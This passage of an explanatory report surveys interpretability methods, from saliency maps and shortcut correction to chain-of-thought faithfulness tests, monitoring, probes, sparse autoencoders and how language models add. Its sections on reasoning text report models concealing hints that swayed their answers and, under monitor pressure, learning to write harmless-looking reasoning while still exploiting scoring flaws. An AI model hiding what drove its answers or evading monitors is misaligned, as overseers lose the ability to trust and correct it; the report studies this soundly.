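Yang and colleagues' model of map-reading implies that a reviewer is likely to be reassured when a saliency map highlights the cow in an image, because the reviewer would have marked the cow too. Guided backpropagation does the most harm in such cases, because it can produce a crisp outline of the animal even after most of what the network learned has been erased.

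Even a faithful map shows only where the model found something, not which of the properties there it used. With the cat with elephant skin, a network that uses the outline and one that uses the texture could both produce a map that covers the cat. One of Delzer and Bender's datasets contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a network has to classify as early-stage or growing. The proper criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are usually larger, so size is a shortcut. A map that covers the follicle would satisfy an expert whether the network used cell layers or size. In the smiling dataset, every photograph had a watermark and only its opacity predicted the label, so a map that highlighted the watermark would not show that opacity mattered.

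### Testing what a map suggests

Defenders of attributions can accept all this and treat attributions as hypotheses to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues did so with the horse classifier's copyright tag. Adebayo and colleagues' test, which adds the cue and counts the changed answers, would work equally well. A false alarm then leads only to one more experiment. Defenders also advise choosing images that contain the suspected cue and computing the map for the class that the cue goes with. This approach deals with false alarms and misread regions but not with missed cues, because reviewers won't test a cue that no map led them to suspect.

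A *counterfactual image* is a picture that a program has changed slightly and realistically until the model's answer flips. Making one both finds a feature that affects the answer and tests its effect, rather than only scoring pixels. In Delzer and Bender's smiling dataset, changing the mouth in one image flipped the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". In another, the program left the mouth alone and flipped the answer by making the watermark bolder. The change shows both where the relevant feature is and that its boldness matters.

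Their study compared five methods, three of them based on explanation techniques, for correcting a network that relies on a shortcut. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and shortcut, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, then averaged the results, giving rare combinations the same weight as common ones. The last column below averages these figures over the nine versions.

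| Method | What it does | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 64.7 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight in training to the groups with the most error | 71.3 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal representation | 75.2 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 78.9 |
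| CFKD | Retrains on counterfactual images that changed the model's answer but not the true one | 84.1 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine versions. For the other four methods, the researchers had to supply the true group of each image, which an ordinary developer wouldn't know. When they used SpRAy's groups instead, the results were usually worse. RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

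The averages make the ranking look more secure than it is. Bender also helped develop CFKD. CFKD needs a teacher to decide whether each edited image belongs to the new class, and this study used a network trained on balanced data in place of a human expert. DFR normally uses fresh images, but here it had to reuse training images, most of which the networks already classified perfectly. In most of the datasets, each rare group had only two images for choosing among the corrected versions of a network. On one of the two tissue datasets, CFKD left accuracy unchanged at 75.4%, while DFR raised it to 81.8%.

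## Can a model's written reasoning be read as its grounds?

A language model can explain an answer in sentences instead of highlighted words. Many models write out a series of steps, called *reasoning text* or chain of thought, before they answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model will typically write that it needs the third side, use Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, and add the three sides to get 30 cm. Readers naturally take these steps to be the model's grounds.

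A model's written reasoning takes part in its computation. A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and computes each token from the question and everything it has written so far. *State over Tokens* (2025) compares reasoning text to a program's *state*, the information a program has to keep in order to continue. Different computations can lead to the same state, so a state, unlike a log, doesn't record what the program has done. The model may have got "13 cm" from the Pythagorean theorem or from many training examples of triangles with sides of 5, 12 and 13, and it can use the number in the next step either way.

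A reviewer who reads a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer may miss something that affected the answer but doesn't appear in the text, or may misjudge which sentences affected what the model wrote next.

### Cues that the text leaves out

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They add a cue to a question, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the cue. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023; summarised in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026). In one version, the right option in the prompt's worked examples was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position, and their accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as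 36%. In their written reasoning, the models never mentioned the position and argued in detail for whichever option they had chosen.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer models trained to write long reasoning texts, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of space.

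Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose developers publish the weights. Some of them came out in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong option:

- A Stanford professor believes that this option is right.
- The model chose this option in an earlier conversation.
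- The option appears in position A.
- Tags around the question give the option as the answer key.
- The automated grading system expects this option.
- Someone has obtained this answer through unauthorised access to a database.

Young counted an answer as influenced if it differed from the model's answer without the hint and matched the option the hint pointed to. The *faithfulness rate* is then

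influenced answers whose reasoning text acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

The hints influenced 10,276 answers, not counting the hint that only moved an option. Young classified the reasoning texts in two ways. In the first, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the text relied on the hint to reach the answer. In the second, a program searched for phrases that referred to the hint, such as "the professor believes", and three other language models judged the texts without any.

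| Model | Rate according to phrases and three judges (%) | Rate according to Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4 | 60.9 |
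| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Model size explains little of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think each have 32 billion parameters, but the acknowledgement rates Claude Sonnet 4 found for them differ by almost 25 percentage points. The kind of hint mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the texts acknowledged the unauthorised answer in 79.4% of cases, the grading system in 77.7% and the answer-key tags in 69.9%, but the professor in only 53.9% and the earlier conversation in 35.5%. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Finding that a model's text mentions one kind of cue is therefore no basis for assuming that it mentions others.

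### What the rates measure

Suppose a reasoning text begins "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C, but let me check", and then argues for C. A search for phrases would count this as an acknowledgment of the hint. A judge might not, because the argument doesn't appeal to the professor. For the professor hint, the phrase search gave an acknowledgment rate of 97.3% and the judge gave 53.9%. Young also reports that agreement between classifiers on this hint was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Nearly all the texts mentioned the professor, but how many disclosed the professor's influence depends on what counts as disclosure. Young had no human labels to check the classifications against.

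Some of the "influenced" answers may also have changed for other reasons. Moving the target option to position A, the weakest of the six hints, produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, about 3%. If 186 of the 650 cases for the hint about an earlier conversation were accidental switches, they would have had no influence to disclose. Assuming none of the texts in those cases mentioned the hint, the disclosure rate among the remaining 464 would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Barez and colleagues cite a similar warning from Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

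The same model's rate of acknowledging hints can also vary widely between studies. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. We therefore can't conclude from the higher rates that newer models disclose more. A comparison within one study is better evidence that training a model to reason increases disclosure. Barez and colleagues report that Chua and Evans found DeepSeek-R1 mentioning hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training.

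A reviewer may see only the final answer, or a summary of the reasoning text. Young searched reasoning texts and final answers for phrases related to the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. He takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have acknowledged. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of a single letter can't mention a hint. Either way, a reviewer who can't see the reasoning text may not learn that a hint influenced the answer. Seeing the reasoning text doesn't always help, though. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found no acknowledgment in either the reasoning text or the answer in 11.8% of cases where a model had followed a hint.

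*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests for this gap by writing the cue into the reasoning text itself, so that it is certain to be there, and then checking whether the model discloses it to the user. For example, the researchers insert an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. As the title indicates, models generally don't disclose the cue.

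### Which sentences mattered

Even a complete reasoning text can mislead a reader who misunderstands how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each solve the same 15 school maths problems, which gave 30 reasoning texts.

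To find the real dependencies, they deleted one sentence at a time:

1. They chose a target sentence and cut the text off just before it.
2. They removed one earlier sentence, left the others in place, and had the model continue from there.
3. A language model rated how similar in meaning the new sentence was to the original target. A rating of 2 or less out of 10 counted as a change and 8 or more as no change. The researchers discarded anything in between.

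They repeated this for each earlier sentence except the one immediately before the target, because the model would have written that one again. They also turned off the randomness in the model's word choice, so that only the deletion could change the result. They checked 200 of the similarity ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

Eighty people with a university degree and English as their first language then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a problem, the reasoning text up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences, only one of which had changed the target when removed. Participants also saw how the replacement sentence began. The best scorers earned a bonus.

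Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The best participant got 48% and the worst 12%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time. The paper's abstract still gives 42% in the revised version of 28 August 2025, while the results section gives 40%. With 25 questions, 42% is impossible, since 10 right answers make 40% and 11 make 44%. Guessing would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time, so agreement among readers is hardly evidence that they are right. Over all 50 questions, the most popular choice was also right 40% of the time. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, which suggests that people's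 shared reading of the text contains some information about the model, though it is usually wrong.

Readers picked the right sentence 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% of the time for Qwen3-32B's. The second figure is below chance, so readers' intuitions about Qwen3-32B's texts tended to lead them away from the right sentence. With only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual questions could account for part of the difference.

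A sentence in a model's written reasoning can depend on an earlier one that readers don't expect. In one question, a customer buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that. DeepSeek-R1 works out a price of $3 for the cheaper glasses and a total of $64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" This sentence depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight on to state the total cost. Most participants thought the sentence depended on the calculation of the $3 price.

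### Is deleting a sentence a fair test?

A deletion test can miss a dependency when the model has the same information from two sources. In another problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and one option was an earlier sentence giving the same distance. Removing that sentence made no difference, presumably because the distance is also in the question. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A participant who chose the sentence with the distance would have been wrong about the effect of deleting it, but might still have been right about what the model was using. The rule that answers "cow" for either a cow shape or grass raises the same problem, because when both are present, removing one doesn't change the answer.

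The test can also exaggerate a dependency. With randomness turned off, the model always writes its most probable continuation. Suppose it gives "Wait, is that right?" a probability of 0.51 and "Therefore" a probability of 0.49. A deletion that shifts each by only 0.02 replaces one sentence with the other, and the experiment records a complete change of meaning. *Thought Branches* (2025) instead uses *resampling*. It has the model continue many times from different points in the text and measures how much the distribution of final answers shifts, so a shift of 0.02 would be recorded as 0.02.

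Barez and colleagues also object that a text with a sentence deleted may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's next sentence may change because the input is unusual and not because the deleted sentence mattered. They regard separating the two explanations as an open problem. Photographs with animals pasted into them raise the same problem. One control would be to delete uninformative sentences and see how often the next sentence changes anyway. Levy and colleagues' results suggest that it would change fairly often, since "Okay, let's see" carries no information.

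A more basic limit is that the experiment measures changes in the next sentence, while a prediction's grounds are what the *answer* depends on. In the problem about the glasses, the model had already reached $64 before the target sentence. Someone who thought the total rested on the $5 and $3 prices might have been right about the answer and still failed the question. The study is good evidence that people can't predict how a model's text will develop if a sentence is missing. Levy and colleagues consider this ability necessary for using the text as an explanation, but a reviewer who only wants to know whether an answer used the price may not need it. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the price in the text and ask people to predict the new total.

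### The case against treating the text as an explanation

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful reasoning text. Its steps must matter to the answer, so that replacing one with its opposite would make a difference. The answer must come from those steps and not from some unstated reason. The text must include every important cause, though not every detail of the computation. The reasoning must be sound by the standards of the subject. This last condition is doubtful. They say it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but later call all four jointly necessary. "There is grass, so it's a cow" is bad reasoning, but it would be a faithful explanation of the grass classifier's answer.

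The hint experiments provide evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit causes of its answer. Barez and colleagues add cases in which the written steps don't lead to the answer. A model may state that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm, then use 13 cm in the next step and reach the right perimeter without mentioning the correction. A reader who followed the steps as written would get 33 cm instead of 30 cm. They also cite an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12.

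Barez and colleagues think the gaps between a model's written reasoning and its actual computation are partly due to how language models are built. A model processes many things in parallel, and may recall that 144 is 12 squared while carrying out a calculation that gives the same result. A text has to present one step after another, so it can describe at most one of these routes. For instance, when asked how it had added two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku described ordinary carrying, though its internals showed that it had also used another method. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence on parallel processing comes from small models.

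Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and used GPT-4o to classify each paper's claims. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument relied on the reasoning text as an account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. Barez and colleagues accept the use of reasoning text, but want anyone who presents it as an explanation to test it and report the results.

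The form of the text may encourage misplaced trust. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) note that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" resemble careful human thought. In their account, this resemblance lets people see the system as something that could take over their judgment. Whether they do hand it over depends on whether they also think the system is more competent than they are. People know that other people can think, for example, but wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues also worry that a convincing argument on one narrow task will lead users to credit the system with much broader abilities.

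They conclude that asking models to give users reasons should be "actively discouraged", although they accept that reasoning text can make answers more accurate. This is a strong recommendation given the evidence. They describe the evidence that such misconceptions lead people to defer to AI as anecdotal, and say that reasoning text doesn't necessarily increase deference. Testing whether it does would require showing people the same answers with and without the text, and measuring how often they accept wrong ones. The recommendation would also deprive reviewers of clues, such as the phrases that revealed a hint in most of Young's reasoning texts.

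### When a model can't do the task without the text

Reasoning text may be least informative when the prompt contains a hint. The model can copy an option from the hint without any intermediate steps, so what it writes before the answer may have nothing to do with the choice. But a model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a harder problem takes more sequential steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so its answer depends on the text.

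Emmons, Jenner and colleagues state the consequence for safety in the title of a 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A *monitor* is a person or program that reads reasoning text for signs of misbehaviour. If a harmful plan is so complicated that the model must work it out in writing, the monitor has a chance to catch it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also propose using reasoning text for monitoring, and describe this tool as new and fragile. Barez and colleagues accept much of this reply, agreeing that faithfulness should be judged task by task and that a monitor can be useful even if the text leaves out a lot.

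A reviewer can test whether a model needs its written reasoning to solve a task. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of scheduling problems when it writes out its reasoning, but only 25%, the same as guessing, when it has to answer at once. The model evidently needs to write something before answering, but it may not need those particular words. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and others in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. The extra tokens gave them more computation. So the reviewer should replace the reasoning with filler of the same length. If accuracy stays at 90%, the content of the text wasn't needed. If it falls back to 25%, the reviewer can change an intermediate result in the text and check that the answer changes to match.

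Written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach its answer. A model that sets loan terms might need to write out a long calculation of the repayments, and every line might affect the result, but the applicant's name could still have influenced the interest rate it started from. A monitor that looks for cheating can succeed by finding one incriminating sentence, whereas a reviewer who has to establish that the name played no part needs to know that nothing is missing. The reviewer can't establish that by reading the text, but can test whether the name matters by changing it and running the model again.

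Training can also make the text less informative. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, which found that reasoning text can reveal when a model is exploiting flaws in how its developers score its work. But when the developers made a monitor's verdict on this text part of the score, models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to use the same strategies. Young reports a related result from Chen and colleagues. As training taught models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer has rewarded the model for how its reasoning text looks.

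### Training models to describe their own computations

For some tasks, developers can make the answer depend on the written steps. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. A reader can trace how the answer follows from the program. But a hidden cue could still have affected which program the model wrote, and many questions can't be turned into programs.

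Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to train models to give accurate explanations. They first published the work in November 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They used existing analysis methods to work out correct answers to three kinds of question about a model, then trained an *explainer* model to produce those answers:

- Which inputs activate a given internal pattern? If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names".
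- How would the output change if part of the model's internal activity came from a different input? For example, the researchers might run the model on a sentence about Paris but insert activity from one about Rome.
- How would the answer change if part of the input, such as "Hint: B", were missing?

In the main experiments, the explainers explained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Some explainers were copies of that model and others were different models. The table shows their results on the question about internal patterns. For the first column of scores, a language model compared each description with a reference description. For the second, the researchers used the descriptions to predict when Llama's full internal activity would match a given pattern, and correlated the predictions with what happened. Both scales run up to 100.

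| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with reference descriptions | Prediction of internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, with a pre-trained connection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not trained to explain | 40.1 | 43.3 |
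| Description of the most similar known pattern | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Training clearly helped, at least on the first measure. The explainer needed only 0.8% of the training data to match the method that looks up the most similar known pattern. The copy of the model also did better than the larger and more capable Llama-3.1-70B. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. They report the same advantage on the other two kinds of question.

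The access may depend less on being the same model than on representing things similarly. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, explained Llama-3.1-8B just as well as the copy did. Llama-3.1-70B did badly when it first had to learn to interpret the smaller model's activity. Its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 after the researchers trained a connection that translated the activity into its format. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining.

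Training changes the explainer but not the model it describes, so the explainer isn't strictly explaining itself. It also learns from the results of other methods, so it can repeat their mistakes. If a deletion test misses a dependency, an explainer trained on such tests will learn to leave it out too.

The question about missing input is the most useful of the three for a reviewer, who can check any answer by removing the hint and running the original model again. With only a few suspected cues, it would be simpler to run that test from the start, without an explainer. With thousands of inputs, a trained explainer could save work, provided that the reviewer first measures its accuracy on a random sample of them.

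## What can be learned from a model's internal workings?

A trained explainer can only be as accurate as the methods that supplied its training answers. Those methods examine a model's *internals*, meaning its weights and the activations it computes for an input. A network processes the input in layers, and each layer's activations are a list of numbers, often thousands. If a cow classifier uses grass, some of those numbers must differ between pictures with grass and pictures without it. Finding such a difference is fairly easy, but showing that the prediction depends on it is harder.

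### Probes

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a feature from another model's activations. To look for grass, they run the classifier on labelled pictures, record the activations z at one layer, and fit weights v and a constant b so that

q(z) = v · z + b

is positive for pictures with grass and negative for the rest. If the probe is accurate on new pictures, the layer contains information about grass.

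A classifier may not use information that a probe can find in its activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, z₁ for the cow's shape and z₂ for the amount of grass, and the classifier's score for "cow" is 2z₁. A probe can read the amount of grass perfectly from z₂, but changing z₂ doesn't affect the score. The raw pixels also contain information about grass, so a powerful enough probe could find it without any network.

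In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced models that made little use of information still present in their activations. In all 2,066 training images, land birds appeared on land backgrounds and water birds on water. After ordinary training, the image network DINOv2 classified only 51.6% of images correctly in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Adding a penalty for relying on the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty. With three of the penalties, a detector fitted before this training could still distinguish the two backgrounds almost perfectly from the activations, although the classifier now relied little on the background.

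A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. If two activations have the same sign for grass and opposite signs for sand, no weighted sum of them can separate grass from sand, but their product can. Similarly, after Fel and colleagues removed the difference between the average activations for land and water at an intermediate layer, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.59, close to guessing, while a more flexible probe stayed above 0.98.

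### Concept vectors

A *concept vector* is a direction in which the activations change when a concept is present. The simplest way to estimate one is to take the average activations for pictures with the concept and subtract the average for pictures without it. Researchers can then calculate how fast the model's score s changes as the activations move in that direction:

sensitivity = ∇s(z) · v.

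Here ∇s(z) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. If v = (0, 1) represents grass, a classifier with score 2z₁ has a sensitivity of 0 to grass, and one with score 2z₁ + z₂ has a sensitivity of 1. TCAV, the method that helped people reject a dog-breed classifier that relied on a shortcut, uses a similar measure.

The measured sensitivity can be wrong if the vector for a concept also reflects features that tend to appear with it. In the invented set of 1,000 pictures, 475 of the 500 with grass show cows, compared with 25 of the 500 without grass. Let z₁ be 1 for a cow shape and z₂ be 1 for grass. The average activations are then (0.95, 1) with grass and (0.05, 0) without it, and the vector for "grass" is the difference between them, (0.9, 1). A classifier that uses only shape, with a score of z₁, has a sensitivity of 0.9 to this vector, although grass has no effect on the score.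 Showing the same subjects on both backgrounds gives the vector (0, 1) and the correct sensitivity of 0. Fel and colleagues did this with 64 birds, each on land and on water.

The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for controlling its effect. One experiment kept DINOv2's weights fixed and trained only the part that produces the label. Penalising reliance on the difference-of-averages direction gave about 90% accuracy in the worst combination, compared with about 80% when using the direction of a probe fitted to the same pictures.

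Like a gradient map, this kind of sensitivity measures only the effect of a slight change, so it can be zero for a concept that the prediction depends on.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors need someone to name a concept first. A *sparse autoencoder* proposes candidates. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of a few items from a long list:

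x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is its strength for the current input. The list has many more items than x has numbers, but training keeps most of the strengths at zero. Researchers call the items features, but this report calls them *internal features* to distinguish them from properties of the input. *PSF-Med* (2026), which investigates why the medical model MedGemma 4B changes its answers when someone rewords a question, uses an autoencoder with about 16,000 internal features. About 77 are active for each token, and together they reproduce 99.46% of the variation in the activations.

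To name an internal feature, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, had a language model do this for medical image networks. In the best case, ten features recovered 87.8% of the performance that the full set of activations gave on later tasks. These features are a convenient summary of the activations, but a system built on all the activations may depend on other features. The ten might also include a shortcut such as a hospital mark.

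The names guessed for a model's internal features can mislead. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for the doctor. One neuron makes it choose the masculine "el". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man a doctor, the neuron's strongest inputs fit the labels "doctor" and "male" equally well. The choice of label matters because the model appears to infer gender from a profession if the neuron is labelled "doctor", but only to pass on a gender already given in the text if it is labelled "male". A reviewer could decide between the labels by trying sentences about female doctors and male teachers, but someone who finds "doctor" the obvious reading may not think to do so. People who label features can therefore project their own concepts onto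 a model, and a language model trained on human writing can make the same mistake when it does the labelling.

An internal feature found using one kind of input may also behave differently on another. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat transcripts to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

### Changing the activations

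The strongest evidence comes from intervening on a model's internal features and observing whether its answer changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". If the model had memorised "Austin" as the answer to this question, the swap should have made no difference.

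The researchers found which features to change by using *circuit tracing*, a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It produces a graph whose links estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The graph is a hypothesis about the steps of the computation, and researchers can test it with interventions like the one on Texas.

These interventions can mislead because the inserted activations may form a combination that no real input would produce, much as pasting a cow into an image leaves unnatural edges. Lee and colleagues add that changing one internal feature often affects several behaviours, and that the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. A single striking example is therefore weak evidence of what a model generally does.

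### How language models add

Addition is a good test of these methods because people know several ways to add that all give the same total. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Anthropic found that it used two parallel paths, one to estimate the sum and the other to work out its last digit. If, for example, the first path puts the sum between 90 and 99 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

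Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations represent a number a roughly as a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each T works like a clock with T hours. On the ten-hour clock, 36 falls at 6 and 59 falls at 9, and moving 9 hours forward from 6 gives 5. The same procedure on the hundred-hour clock gives 95. Together with the plain number a, the clocks form a shape that the researchers call a helix.

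They tested this by giving a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's activations with their formula's version of the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by an average of 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with as many components as the formula. But for multiplying by 1.5, the formula did worse than the standard summary (5.16 against 6.65), so the helix probably leaves out something that GPT-J uses there. The tests covered only problems that the model could solve, so the account may not explain the 19.5% of sums that GPT-J got wrong.

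A third account is closer to what children learn. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for separate groups of neurons that produce the units, tens and hundreds. In one example, they ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573, which differs from 578 only in the last digit.

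The swap often failed, though. Across 200 pairs of sums, it gave exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. For Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups were also large, together containing about 60% of the neurons in the main processing blocks of Llama 3 8B's layers. The main experiments used only sums without carries, but a supplementary experiment on Llama 3 8B suggested that the model uses the same mechanism for sums with carries.

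Other researchers doubt that models do arithmetic by a single method. Nikankin and others describe a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each contribute to the answer. One neuron may respond when the result lies in a certain range, another when the result leaves a certain remainder after division. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) builds on this work and reports that three Llama 3 models use some of the same neurons for plain sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

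| Account | Models | Last digit | Rest of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Its own path | Rough size of the whole sum |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Ten-hour clock | Other clocks and a straight line |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Its own group of neurons | A separate group for each digit |
| Naganna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B | Many small heuristics | Many small heuristics |

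Most of these accounts include a mechanism for the last digit, but they differ on the other digits. If a model estimates the size of the whole sum, altering that estimate should tend to change the hundreds and tens together, whereas each can change alone if the model works digit by digit. The swaps in Llama 3 8B favour the digit-by-digit account for three-digit sums without carries. Nobody in these studies tried the same swaps on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and different models may have learned different methods.

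Differences between models can't fully explain why the four accounts differ, because three of them include a Llama 3 model of about 8 billion parameters. The accounts may partly describe the same computation in different terms. A helix describes how the activations represent a number, while a heuristic describes what one neuron responds to, and many such neurons could together turn the hand of a clock. Either way, we can't yet say whether Llama adds as a person does. Even in the digit-by-digit account, the model works on all the digits at once, whereas a child works from right to left so that each carry is ready when it's needed.

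### Finding and removing a shortcut

A reviewer of a medical or hiring model needs to know which cues it uses, and may be able to find out without a full account of its computation. Marks and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a classifier that labelled short biographies as those of professors or nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could choose labels by gender instead of profession. The researchers examined the internal features that affected its answers, judged which ones concerned gender, and switched those off. The classifier then relied much more on profession, although the researchers hadn't trained it on any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

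Fel and colleagues gave the search for suspicious features to a language model. Their task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. The researchers then proceeded as follows:

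1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 internal features on the activations of RAD-DINO, an existing X-ray network.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from the rest.
3. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 what each feature highlighted and how likely it was to be a spurious cue, without giving it any labels for drains.
4. They used the highest-scoring features to estimate directions in the activations, and trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on them.

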